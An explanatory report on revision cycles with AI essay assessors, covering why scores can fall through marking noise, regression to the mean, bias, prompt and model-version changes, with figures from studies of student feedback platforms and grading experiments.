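# Why repeatedly applying an AI assessor's suggestions can lower the score

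## What is a revision cycle with an AI assessor, and what would it mean for it to converge?

An AI assessor is a language model that takes a piece of work and returns a score, comments, or both. In a revision cycle, a student submits a draft, revises it using the comments, and submits it again. The scores of successive drafts form a score trajectory. The trajectory sometimes climbs and then levels off, as a student who follows the comments would reasonably expect, but it can also fall, swing up and down, or decline slowly while the assessor keeps returning new comments.

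### Where students meet AI assessors

In spring 2026 the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Seventy percent used AI for schoolwork, and 40% of those users got feedback from it after writing their own answer. Users were far more likely to use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini (68%) than dedicated tutors such as Khanmigo (14%). A general chatbot has no marking criteria for the assignment unless somebody pastes them in. NORC did not ask whether students revised their answers and went back for more feedback.

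Schools and universities also supply their own assessors. Singapore's education ministry has built a marking tool called Markly. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes a secondary school class using it in August. The students were on the sixth draft of a social media post, two weeks after finishing the first. Their teacher reviews the comments before students see them and chooses not to use the tool's grades, so the class goes through many cycles without seeing a score. In England and Wales, No More Marking offers schools a system in which human and AI judges compare pieces of writing in pairs, and students also get AI feedback. Companies selling learning platforms to universities now advertise built-in AI grading, as Copeland (2026) notes in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*.

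In some university courses, a person reviews the model's feedback before the student sees it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial with 354 economics students whose teaching assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss the AI's suggestions. In other courses, students use the tool on their own. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) collected 2,988 cases of AI feedback on essays by 283 Estonian undergraduates. Each student chose a tool, and all used a common prompt. There were about ten cases per student, but we can't tell from the count how often anyone sent the same essay back.

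Records of students resubmitting one piece of work are scarcer and smaller. In *The Brand War* (2026), a study of a writing game for learners of English, GPT-4.1 scored up to five attempts. Nineteen students used the AI feedback, eleven came back for a second review and three used all five. Two studies of CyberScholar, a platform that gives AI feedback against a rubric, found similar behaviour. Some pupils in *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026) ran the review again after revising to see whether their scores had changed. Some students in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) treated the tool as a scoring engine and revised to raise their rating.

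### How a language model marks an essay

The model receives a single prompt containing instructions, the essay and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and levels for marking. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which opens with "You are an expert essay grader" and asks for a number from 1 to 6. A fuller version also describes every level, from "clear and consistent mastery" at the top to "severe flaws" at the bottom. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), Wang, Makarova and colleagues asked three models from 2024 for more detailed marking of 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. They requested a score out of ten on each of nine criteria, with an optional comment after each score.

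The model then generates text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The score comes out in the same way as any other word. If z_k is the model's raw preference for token k, the probability of choosing it is

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that, at the point where the score belongs, a model gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "3" and 0.2 to "5" when T is 1. Sampling at that temperature, the same essay gets a 4 only half the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and the essay gets a 4 on every run. Researchers often choose that setting so that others can reproduce their results. It does not make the scores smooth, however. Where two neighbouring scores are almost equally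 probable, a trivial edit can tip the output from one to the other, and on a six-point scale that is a whole level.

A trained human examiner has a standard learned from marked examples, which this procedure lacks. According to *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026), raters for BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English, attend workshops with real responses before they score live ones. A language model has no such stored scale, only the words of the rubric and general associations from its training. Schools can narrow the gap by supplying examples. Before the Singapore class used Markly, the teacher marked three to five scripts in detail and fed them into the system.

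The rubric may also influence the score less than its layout suggests. Huang and colleagues studied 25 small open models as they scored BESTEP responses. For each criterion, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated good essays from copies spoiled on that criterion alone. They then pushed the activity along these directions to see how the score changed. On an essay with spoiled grammar, pushing along the grammar direction moved the score more than pushing along the vocabulary direction, but only by about 2% of the effect. The largest model had about ten billion parameters, and none had the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the result may not carry over to the products students use. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an AI assessor measures each criterion separately and adds up the results.

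The model also has no memory of the earlier draft. Unless the application puts the previous draft and comments into the prompt, the model treats a fifth draft as it would a stranger's first. A student who pastes each new draft into the same chat supplies that history, so their assessor differs somewhat from that of a student who opens a new chat each time.

An AI assessor's comments and score need not come from the same process. In Wang and colleagues' default set-up, the model wrote the score first, so its comment on a criterion could not have been the reasoning behind that criterion's score. *FeedEval* (2026), a study of essay feedback, had GPT-5.1 write comments given a human's score, the rubric, or both. With only the rubric, the model commented without seeing any score. A student who sees "72" above a list of suggestions will probably assume the list explains the missing 28 points, but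 it may not.

### The cycle in symbols

Let y_t be draft number t, s_t its score and f_t the comments on it. The assessor A works from the draft, the rubric and instructions r, and an element of chance ξ_t from sampling:

(s_t, f_t) = A(y_t, r, ξ_t)

The reviser R, a student or another language model, makes the next draft from the current draft and its comments:

y_(t+1) = R(y_t, f_t)

Nothing in the revision cycle requires s_(t+1) to be higher than s_t. A computer search that climbs towards a better score checks each change and discards it if the score drops. Most students would run the revision cycle without this check. Each new draft would replace the old one even if it scored lower, and the next comments would apply to the new draft.

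A further quantity is missing from both equations: the true quality of the draft, q_t. Nobody observes it directly. The usual estimate is a blind human mark, from a person who does not know which draft is the earlier one or how it was produced, and an average over several such people is better. The score then splits into

s_t = q_t + b(y_t) + e_t

where b(y_t) is the assessor's bias on that text, the part of the score that comes from features a careful human marker would weigh differently, and e_t is chance. For the change from one draft to the next, subtract:

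s_(t+1) − s_t = [q_(t+1) − q_t] + [b(y_(t+1)) − b(y_t)] + [e_(t+1) − e_t]

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools gave higher marks on average than people did. If this generosity were the same for every draft, it would cancel when one draft's score is subtracted from another's, so it could neither cause a fall in the score nor hide one. But a bias that changes as the text changes can distort the trajectory of scores, for instance if the assessor gives longer essays higher marks and the essay grows with every revision.

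### Three kinds of convergence

To converge is to settle down over cycles, and in this loop three different things can settle.

The text converges when y_(t+1) stays equal to y_t, or in practice when the share of words changed stays very small. The score converges when s_t stays within a narrow band, which should be no narrower than the assessor's marking noise (how much its score varies when it re-marks the same text). The comments converge when f_t no longer contains any requests for changes.

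In special cases, one kind of convergence causes another. If the reviser changes only what the comments request, the text stops changing when there are no comments. If the assessor is deterministic, an unchanged text always gets the same score and comments. Ordinary use rarely meets these conditions, so the text, the score and the comments can each settle without the others. A student who stops editing and resubmits the identical file to an assessor with sampling switched on may get a new score and new suggestions. On a six-level scale, an essay can score 5 on four drafts in a row while the student replaces whole paragraphs and the comments keep coming. A tool that comments only on spelling and grammar will run out of things to flag, though the student may keep rewriting the argument and the score may keep changing.

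Of the three, the comments seem least likely to settle on their own. Wang and colleagues told their models that comments were optional, but all three models commented every time, and every comment identified at least one problem. Among the human experts, one commented on only 24% of the criteria. Two others commented on nearly all of them, but only 56% and 63% of their comments identified a problem. The number of problems a model named also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o named an average of 2.1 per comment when one prompt covered all nine criteria, and 6.1 on the same essays when each criterion had its own prompt.

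Higher scores went with fewer problems in that study, but only loosely. The rank correlation ranged from −0.23 to −0.56 across the models and prompting arrangements, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. These were single assessments of unrevised student work by models that are now old, so they cannot show how a current assessor would respond to a tenth draft. But they suggest that a writer who plans to stop when the comments stop could keep revising for a long time.

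None of the three definitions includes q_t. A score can settle at a low level, and a text can settle under repeated rewriting without getting better.

### Reading a trajectory

Take an invented essay whose five drafts score 68, 74, 71, 75 and 70.

A single fall is any step at which s_(t+1) is lower than s_t. This essay has two, from 74 to 71 and from 75 to 70. Oscillation means repeated rises and falls, which can be measured by counting changes of direction. Here the steps are +6, −3, +4 and −5, so the score changes direction three times, the most possible in four steps. Oscillation also covers edits that undo earlier edits, which can happen even when the score does not change.

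Downward drift is a tendency for later drafts to score lower than earlier ones, even if some individual revisions raise the score. Whether this essay shows it depends on which draft one starts from. A straight line fitted through all five scores rises by half a point per cycle, but without the first draft it falls by 0.8 of a point per cycle. If the student had continued and received 72, 67, 69 and 64, the drift would be clearer, because after the 75 each high would be lower than the one before, and so would each low. With so few scores, the original sequence could also come from an essay whose quality stayed at about 72, if the assessor's marks for an unchanged text varied by up to four points either way.

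Now take the last step, from 75 to 70, and suppose that the comments on the fourth draft recommended adding a counter-argument. The five lost points can arise in three places:

- In the marking. The fifth draft is as good as the fourth, but chance gave it a lower number, or the assessor's bias works against something in the new text. In the equation, e or b has changed and q has not.
- In the advice. The student does exactly what the comment recommends and the essay suffers for it, perhaps because the counter-argument takes up space that the main argument needed.
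- In the revising. A counter-argument was what the essay lacked, but the paragraph the student wrote contradicts the conclusion. If a language model did the revising, it may have altered sentences that nobody had complained about.

More than one of these can affect the same cycle, and they can partly cancel. If a revision improves the work by three points but the mark is eight points too low by chance, the score hides the improvement. The student sees only the 70 and a new set of comments.

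## How often do students' marks fall after they revise on automated feedback?

After students revised on automated feedback, 13% of texts scored lower in one large collection of revisions and about 36% did in another. The average mark rose in both. Most of these students revised only once, so the figures describe a single revision better than a long series.

### A year of voluntary revisions

PEER is a free website where German school students submit a piece of writing and receive comments from a language model. Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci, in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (2026), analysed 23,650 pieces submitted between December 2023 and November 2024. PEER stores no user identities, so the researchers matched drafts by the similarity of their wording. They found 2,800 texts that someone had revised and resubmitted at least once. This method would miss a student who discarded the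 draft and started again. The revisions it found were mostly light, and on average about 15% of the text changed between drafts.

The comments came from GPT-3, which was already an old model at the time. To measure the effect of revising, the researchers had a different model, OpenAI's o1, score all 7,564 drafts on a five-level scale. The students never saw these scores. In an earlier test, o1's overall scores had a correlation of 0.74 with German teachers' scores.

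Between the first and last drafts, the overall score rose for 19.3% of the texts, stayed the same for 67.3% and fell for 13%, so about 40% of the scores that changed went down. The average gain was 0.067 of a level. If every change had been a single level, the average gain would have been 0.063 (0.193 − 0.13), so larger jumps must have been rare or have cancelled out. The scale is so coarse that many real changes in quality would not change the score.

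The average gain was larger for texts with more revisions, up to four:

| Revisions made | Texts | Average change in overall score, first to last draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,864 | +0.049 |
| 2 | 527 | +0.076 |
| 3 | 195 | +0.154 |
| 4 | 81 | +0.198 |
| 5 | 52 | +0.135 |

The averages show no sign of a general decline, although the last group is small and its gain could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 13% whose scores fell include texts with any number of revisions, so a rising average among texts revised several times does not rule out falls along the way. The largest average gain between drafts came at the first revision (0.045). Later gains were smaller and more erratic, and the scores for the headline and the main part sometimes declined. Students also chose whether to continue, so those who revised four times may have been more motivated, or had more help from a teacher, than those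 who stopped after one.

The starting score mattered more than the number of revisions. Texts that began at level 1 or 2 gained 0.387 on average and those at level 3 gained 0.208, but the 1,643 texts that began at level 4 or 5 lost 0.035. Some of that loss could have occurred even if no revision made a text worse. A text already at level 5 can only stay there or fall, and a text that scored high at first partly by luck will tend to score lower next time (regression to the mean). Still, a student with a good first draft should not have expected the score to rise.

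The amount of text changed was practically uncorrelated with the change in score. Advice on a criterion also did not reliably raise the score for it. When the first set of recommendations mentioned the conclusion, the score for the conclusion rose in the next draft in 25.3% of cases. For linguistic style, the figure was 10.7%.

Bühler and colleagues also summarise a controlled study by Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein (2025) of 937 German students in grades 7 to 9. All were asked to revise after automated feedback. A fifth made no changes, and 47% revised without improving. The 47% includes students whose scores stayed the same, so it is an upper limit on the share whose scores fell.

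### Nine thousand redrafted stories

The 36% figure comes from No More Marking, a company whose human and AI judges compare pieces of writing in pairs. In March 2026, pupils aged 10 and 11 wrote a story in response to a picture. They later received a mixture of human and AI feedback and wrote the story again. According to the company's *Assessing Primary Writing Year 6 Redraft* (2026), the second piece was meant to be a redraft of the first, and the company placed both on the same scale.

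*Is AI feedback true but useless?*, by No More Marking, reports on nearly 9,000 pupils from 211 schools who revised their work after AI feedback. On the second attempt, 64% of pupils scored higher and "the rest went backwards." The average score rose by 8 scaled points, about a fifth of the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

No More Marking is reporting on its own product, though the result is not especially flattering. In *How do you know your feedback is working?*, the company says the project is not a "gold-standard" randomised trial. No group of pupils redrafted without feedback, a point the results post's author accepted when a reader raised it. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a second go. A randomised trial of 459 German students, which Bühler and colleagues also summarise, compared revising with GPT-3.5 feedback against revising with none, and found an advantage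 of 0.19 standard deviations for the feedback.

Pupils also received more than the AI's comments, since schools could add their own advice and present the feedback however they liked. No More Marking's *How do students redraft their writing?* describes a smaller round in 2025 in which one teacher put her pupils' writing into ChatGPT and asked for five more targets for each child. Because of this other advice, a fall in marks does not show that the AI's comments caused it.

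The marking may also have changed between the two pieces. No More Marking recommended that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons, but suggested that schools might use them for all comparisons on the redraft. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who work for the company, report that its AI and human judges agreed 82–83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans. A different mix of judges would probably have little effect on the average score of 9,000 pupils, but it could change an individual child's score.

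A teacher who took part suggested another explanation in a comment on the results. She thought her stronger pupils wanted to write a new story, while weaker writers adapted and improved the old one. If that was common, some of the 36% fell because the company was comparing two different stories. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits the PEER result that strong first drafts gained least.

The gap between 13% and 36% seems to come partly from the scoring scales. PEER's drafts were scored in five broad levels, and two-thirds of texts stayed at the same level. No More Marking's scale is much finer, so almost every pupil's score must have risen or fallen. Among the PEER texts that changed level, 40% fell, which is close to No More Marking's 36%.

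### When the same AI comments and marks

The trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* is a better test of the feedback itself because it assigned the kind of feedback at random. Its 354 economics students wrote a first and a final draft for each of two assignments. For the first assignment, about half received comments that their teaching assistants wrote with suggestions from an AI system called FeedbackWriter, and the rest received comments that the assistants wrote without it. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Eleven assistants graded 1,366 essays in all.

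To compare the drafts, the researchers used GPT-4o to mark each rubric item as satisfied or missing, following the same procedure that generated FeedbackWriter's suggestions. They did not use the assistants' grades because these were provisional on first drafts and varied between assistants. Scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points with AI-assisted comments and 17 with human comments alone. The standard deviation of the changes was 16 points in both groups.

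Falls are probably rarer than they would be under an independent marker, because feedback and scoring share a procedure, so a student who adds what a comment asks for is adding what the scoring checks for. The scorer also makes mistakes. When a human expert checked 60 essays, GPT-4o agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements, so they differed on about five of the 35 items in a typical essay. The estimated advantage of AI assistance was about two items. Random errors of this size largely cancel across hundreds of essays, but they could easily create or hide a fall for one student.

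*The Brand War* comes closer to an ordinary revision cycle, since the same model marked every attempt and students saw each mark. From first to last attempt, the 19 users' scores rose by an average of 3.7 points out of 100, with individual changes ranging from −5 to +22. That average includes eight students who asked for only one review, so their scores could not change. The other eleven gained about 6.4 points on average.

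A few of these students' scores also dropped slightly from one attempt to the next, which the researchers attributed to variation in the AI's scoring. The students received a score on each of three criteria but no suggestions, so bad advice cannot explain the drops. The three students who used all five reviews gained the most. The class average rose from 65.6 on the first attempt to 81.3 on the fifth, but only those three made a fifth attempt, so part of the rise may reflect which students continued.

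Marks can also fall when students revise coding exercises. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes an AI system that marks exercises in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. Students reached the correct solution on their second attempt on 43 exercises and on their third on 26. The system's developers warn that minor changes to a submission can still lower the mark, even though they configured the language model to be deterministic.

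### Why a rising average can hide many falls

If six pupils gain 20 points each and four lose 10 each, the average gain is 8 points, even though 40% of the pupils' marks have fallen. The average depends only on the total of the changes, so large gains for some pupils can outweigh losses for many others.

The share who fall depends on how large the average change is compared with the spread of the changes. If the changes follow a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

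share who fall = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x. When a study gives no figure for s, one can estimate it from the standard deviation of the marks, σ, and the correlation ρ between students' first and second marks. If the marks are equally spread both times,

s = σ √(2(1 − ρ))

A weak correlation means that students change places a great deal between the two assessments, and so more of them fall.

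No More Marking tried its method at a primary school in Leeds in 2025, and the results allow a check on this formula. No More Marking's *Dynamic writing assessment with AI* reports that the 79 pupils gained 12 points on average, an effect size of 0.29, and that the correlation between their two scores was 0.6. Dividing 12 by 0.29 gives a σ of about 41, which makes s about 37 and the expected share of falls 37%. Of the pupils, 61% improved and 39% did not, so falls were about as common as the average gain and the correlation alone would predict. But the spread of 37 points combines real changes in the writing with differences in the marking, since humans judged all the first drafts and AI judged all the redrafts.

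*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that shows how individual students' marks changed with different kinds of help. In the summer of 2023, 117 university students wrote an essay in English, their second language, and then had an hour to revise it. Researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4, a chat with an expert in academic writing, a set of automated checking tools, or nothing beyond the instructions and rubric. The researchers marked both versions out of 25.

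The GPT-4 group gained the most, averaging 3.6 points, but individual changes ranged from −2 to +10. In the group with the checking tools, they ranged from −5 to +11. With the human expert, the median change was zero, so at least half of those students gained nothing. Marks can evidently also fall after advice that doesn't come from AI.

One row of the published results is wrong. For the group with the checking tools, the table repeats the scores from before revision (mean 14.4) as the scores after revision, but it also lists an average gain of 1.4. The mean after revision should be about 15.8, which is consistent with the mean for all 117 students. The error does not affect the comparison between groups, which used the gains.

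Applying the normal curve to these experiments gives a rough estimate of how many students fell:

| Group | Average change | Standard deviation of changes | Estimated share who fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted comments, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* | +23 percentage points | 16 | 8% |
| Human comments only, same trial | +17 percentage points | 16 | 14% |
| GPT-4, Fan and colleagues | +3.6 out of 25 | 3.1 | 13% |
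| No extra help, same experiment | +1.6 out of 25 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Checking tools, same experiment | +1.4 out of 25 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Human expert, same experiment | +1.5 out of 25 | 3.3 | 33% |

These estimates are calculated from summary figures, not counts of students. Fan and colleagues marked in whole points, so some students in their groups whose marks are estimated to have fallen would have kept the same mark. Even so, the estimates make it plausible that marks fell for about one student in ten in the two groups with the largest average gains.

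### A task with a right answer

In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback*, Lee, Bralin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated AI feedback on a physics problem, which, unlike an essay, has a single correct answer that successive attempts can approach. The question came from a quiz in a large university course. Two stacked blocks move together, and the student has to choose the force that the top block exerts on the bottom one. Each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake, such as getting the direction of the force wrong.

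Before answering, students explained their strategy in words, without numbers or formulas. A language model predicted which mistake, if any, the explanation contained and gave a hint without revealing the answer. Students could revise and resubmit the explanation as often as they liked. About a fifth of them did so, and one student continued for 14 turns.

The model judged that 35 of the students who went back had the force in the wrong direction in their first explanation. Of these, 32 eventually chose the correct answer. The class as a whole did about as well, with fewer than 10% getting the question wrong, compared with more than half in earlier semesters. That comparison is not randomised, and some students may have heard the answer because the course had used the same question in the three previous semesters.

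The model's judgements of the explanations were much less consistent than these results suggest. When students revised an explanation the model had judged correct, it found an error in the new version 32% of the time. Some students may have made their explanations worse, but some of the reversals may also have been the model's mistakes. It assessed each version without seeing the earlier ones, and in a separate test its best set-up identified the type of error only 61% of the time. A student whose explanation went from "correct" to "incorrect" could still get full marks because a fixed answer key decided the mark, whereas a student revising an essay for an AI assessor has no answer key.

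### Individual cases

There are very few well-documented cases of a student following an assessor's suggestion and getting a lower mark for it. No More Marking's *do students respond to feedback* describes the fullest one, from the Leeds school. A boy called Student B scored 503 on his first story and received quiz questions about capital letters and an AI comment about characterisation. In his redraft, he corrected "eiffletower" to "Eiffle tower" but left other capitalisation errors. He acted on the AI comment by naming the children in his story, but did not capitalise their names. The redraft scored 21 points lower.

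The marks are not enough to show whether the suggestion lowered his score by leading him to add words that he then got wrong. A 21-point change is well within the estimated spread of 37 for that school, and the switch from human to AI judges could account for some of it. A classmate, Student A, also followed an AI comment about characterisation, turning a mysterious figure into the main character's mother. She fixed a run-on sentence too, and her score rose by 69 points.

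A group result in *eRevise+RF* (2025) is consistent with Student B's case. The paper describes an automated system that gives pupils feedback on how they use evidence in essays. Among pupils told that their second draft needed more specific details, the average score for completeness of evidence fell by 11.3% in the third. The researchers suggest that pupils may have lost some of their evidence while trying to be more specific. The fall was on one criterion, not in the total mark, and the average doesn't show how individual pupils' scores changed.

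Beyond that, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a comment under the student blog post *When ChatGPT Became My IELTS Writing Coach* (2025), one reader complained that AI feedback was inconsistent and that its scores did not match what a teacher would have given. Another reader, who had given ChatGPT the official IELTS criteria, found its scoring fair. We can't check either claim without the drafts and the marks. Student B's case includes both, but the same judges did not mark the unchanged first draft a second time. At a minimum, we would need that second marking to tell whether the story got worse or the score fell by chance.

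## How much of a fall is only inconsistency in the marking?

Chance alone can lower a score by several points out of 100. In repeat-marking experiments, marking noise has ranged from almost nothing to about 4 points, depending on the assessor. With 4 points of noise, an essay of unchanged quality would occasionally score 12 points lower. A new model version between drafts can lower scores by as much, but that is not noise, because it tends to move everyone's scores in the same direction.

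### How noise turns a gain into a fall

Suppose an assessor marks the same unchanged essay many times, and the marks have standard deviation σ. This is the marking noise, the typical size of e_t in the equation for the score. When the assessor marks two drafts, each mark has its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the change in score has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2, about 41% larger than the standard deviation of a single score.

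Let D be the true gain, meaning the rise in the average mark the assessor would give if it marked each draft many times. If the errors follow a normal curve, then

P(fall) = Φ(−D / (σ√2))

If σ = 3 and D = 2, the noise in the difference is 3 × 1.414 = 4.24 points. The gain is 0.47 times that, and Φ(−0.47) is about 0.32, so roughly a third of students who improve by two points would see their score fall. With a gain of eight points, only 3% would. With no gain (D = 0), the chance of a fall is 50%, or somewhat less in practice, because many assessors give whole marks and the second mark is sometimes identical to the first.

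Over several cycles, inconsistent marking alone makes at least one fall almost certain. If five drafts are equally good, their scores are equally likely to come in any of 120 orders, and all but one of those include a fall.

### Regression to the mean

An essay that deserves 70 and scores 76 by luck will score 70 on average next time, because the next error is as likely to be negative as positive. The student sees a six-point fall after revising and may blame the revision.

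The student can't tell how much of the 76 was luck, but for a whole class the average effect is easy to calculate. Let μ be the class average and τ the standard deviation of the essays' true quality. The share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between essays is

r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and a student who scored s₁ and changed nothing should expect a second mark of μ + r(s₁ − μ). In a class with an average of 65 and a τ of 10, marking noise of 3 points makes r about 0.92. A student who scored 85 should then expect about 83.3, and one who scored 45 should expect about 46.7. If the noise is 6 points, r is 0.74 and each of them should expect to move more than five points towards the average.

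Inconsistent marking affects any comparison between students who resubmit and students who don't. Students who resubmit because of a low mark are more likely than others to have been marked too low by chance, so their average would rise even if they sent back the same file. The average would fall for those who resubmit after a high mark, since more of them were marked too high. Regression to the mean must account for some of the same pattern on PEER, the German feedback website, but how much depends on how inconsistent the scoring was.

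Comparing each new draft's mark with the best so far has a similar effect, since the best mark is probably lucky. If six drafts are equally good, the sixth has a five in six chance of scoring below the best of the first five. With σ = 3, it scores about 3.5 points below that best mark on average.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of twelve language models as essay markers, shows one way to check for the effect. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. On Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. But human marks contain errors too, and sorting essays by an imperfect mark produces some of this pattern by itself.

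Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays in which two trained people had marked each essay, sorted the essays by the first person's mark and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The same precaution would work for revisions if researchers grouped students by one marking of the first draft and measured their gains from another marking of the same draft.

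### What happens when an assessor marks the same work again

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on a real exam. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model, marked each of 435 handwritten geometry papers from a Belgian engineering entrance exam four times. The model decided whether each answer met specific criteria, 28 in all, and ordinary software added up the points.

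All four totals were identical for 49.0% of students, and 94.7% got the same pass or fail verdict every time. The 23 students whose verdict changed were close to the pass mark of 20 out of 40, averaging 19.88. The difference in totals between any two markings had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. This is √2 times the standard deviation of a single marking, σ, so σ is about 0.8 out of 40, or 2 points out of 100.

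These marks do not follow a normal curve, because most papers' totals did not change and a few changed a lot. Across the four markings, 7% of papers varied by more than three points out of 40. Any two markings gave the same total 67.5% of the time, and rises and falls were about equally common, so an unchanged paper scored lower the second time in about 16% of comparisons. Marking was least consistent on the criteria for an open-ended proof, where the model had to judge whether a written argument was sufficient. Essay marking consists largely of such judgments, so it would probably be less consistent than the marking of this exam.

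*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude carry out long tasks on a computer. Claude Code marked 15 handwritten computer graphics papers twice, about a week apart, using the same rubric files and with no memory of the first session. Each paper's two totals differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average and by 2.00 at most, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. If the differences were roughly normal, σ was about 0.7 marks, or 3.5 on a 100-mark scale. Multiple-choice answers got the same mark both times in 96% of cases, but the one drawing question got the same mark on only 5 of the 15 papers.

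Models can mark coursework more consistently than either exam. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark each of 165 psychology assignments from three British universities five times at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the repeated marks was 0.01 out of 100 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.73 for GPT-5.4.

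These universities allow only certain marks, such as 62, 65 and 68, so an average below one point can come from many marks that stay the same and a few that change by three or more. GPT-5.4 put 13.3% of the assignments in more than one degree class across the five markings.

Temperature partly explains why other results are noisier. Sunkavalli's models marked 977 Brazilian essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to the setting many products use. The variance between repeated marks was 1,877, a standard deviation of 43 points out of 1,000, or 4.3 out of 100. Temperature accounted for between 38% and all of that variance, depending on the model. AlGhamdi cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues (2026) that measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell from 0.985 at temperature 0 to 0.750 at temperature 1.

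Even when a marker scores each criterion separately, the errors cancel well in the total only if they are independent. Markers often show a halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences the mark for every criterion. In Sunkavalli's audit, the average correlation between the leftover errors on different criteria was 0.26. With five equally noisy criteria, that correlation makes the error in the total about 43% larger than it would be if the errors were independent.

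It is unclear whether the models' halo effect is worse than people's. The planned comparison suggested it might be, but when Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human markers.

All of these experiments kept the text the same, while a revision changes it. Sunkavalli found that each model also consistently scored some essays higher or lower than its general strictness and the other models' marks would predict. The standard deviation of this effect was 59 points out of 1,000, larger than the noise. Repeat marking cannot reveal the effect because it recurs every time the same model marks the same essay, but a revision could change it even if the essay is no better or worse.

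This is the bias term b(y_t) in the score equation, and it can cause a fall even when σ is zero. The scores of successive drafts will therefore be at least as unpredictable as repeated marks of the same draft, whose spread is σ.

### When the assessor changes between drafts

The noise formula assumes that the same assessor marks both drafts under the same conditions. If the average mark for the same work shifts by c between drafts, the expected change in score is D + c instead of D. A negative c makes falls more likely for every student, and averaging over more essays does not remove the shift.

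Sunkavalli measured c for five changes of model by having the old and new versions mark the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Average shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to attribute to chance. A student who submitted the same essay to Sonnet 4.5 and then to Sonnet 4.6 would lose 13 points out of 100 on average. The shift varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 4.7 to 10.4 points depending on the pair of versions. Even with a standard deviation of 10.4, about 86% of students who improved their essay by 2 points would get a lower score when the assessor changed from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

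The student may not know that anything has changed, because some of the model names developers use are aliases that a provider can redirect to a newer version. All of Sunkavalli's tests ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts may come from how the platform ran the models, but a student would see the same fall in score either way.

Switching to another company's model can make a larger difference. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human marks and Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. A correlation doesn't change if one marker takes the same number of points off every essay, so a school that chooses an assessor by its correlation with teachers' marks can't tell from that figure how strict the assessor is.

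The prompt also affects the marks. Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual spread of grades, and their instructions for reaching a mark. Including the usual grade distribution lowered GPT-5.4's marks by 0.90 points on average. All three models had very little noise, so this shift is larger than the σ of any of them.

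The effects on individual assignments could be larger than the average shift. Adding the full rubric increased Gemini's average error against the human marks by 1.26 points but barely changed the errors of Claude and GPT. No single prompt was best for all three models, and a prompt's rank at one university was a poor predictor of its rank at another.

A student can easily change the prompt by accident, for example by asking for "a mark" on the first draft and "a strict mark against this rubric" on the second. Staying in the same chat changes it too, by adding the first draft and its comments. Corsi and colleagues marked every assignment in a separate request, so their results don't show how much staying in the same chat affects the mark.

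### How well AI marks agree with human marks

An assessor can be consistently wrong, and agreement with human markers varies much more between studies than repeatability does. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. Many used weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

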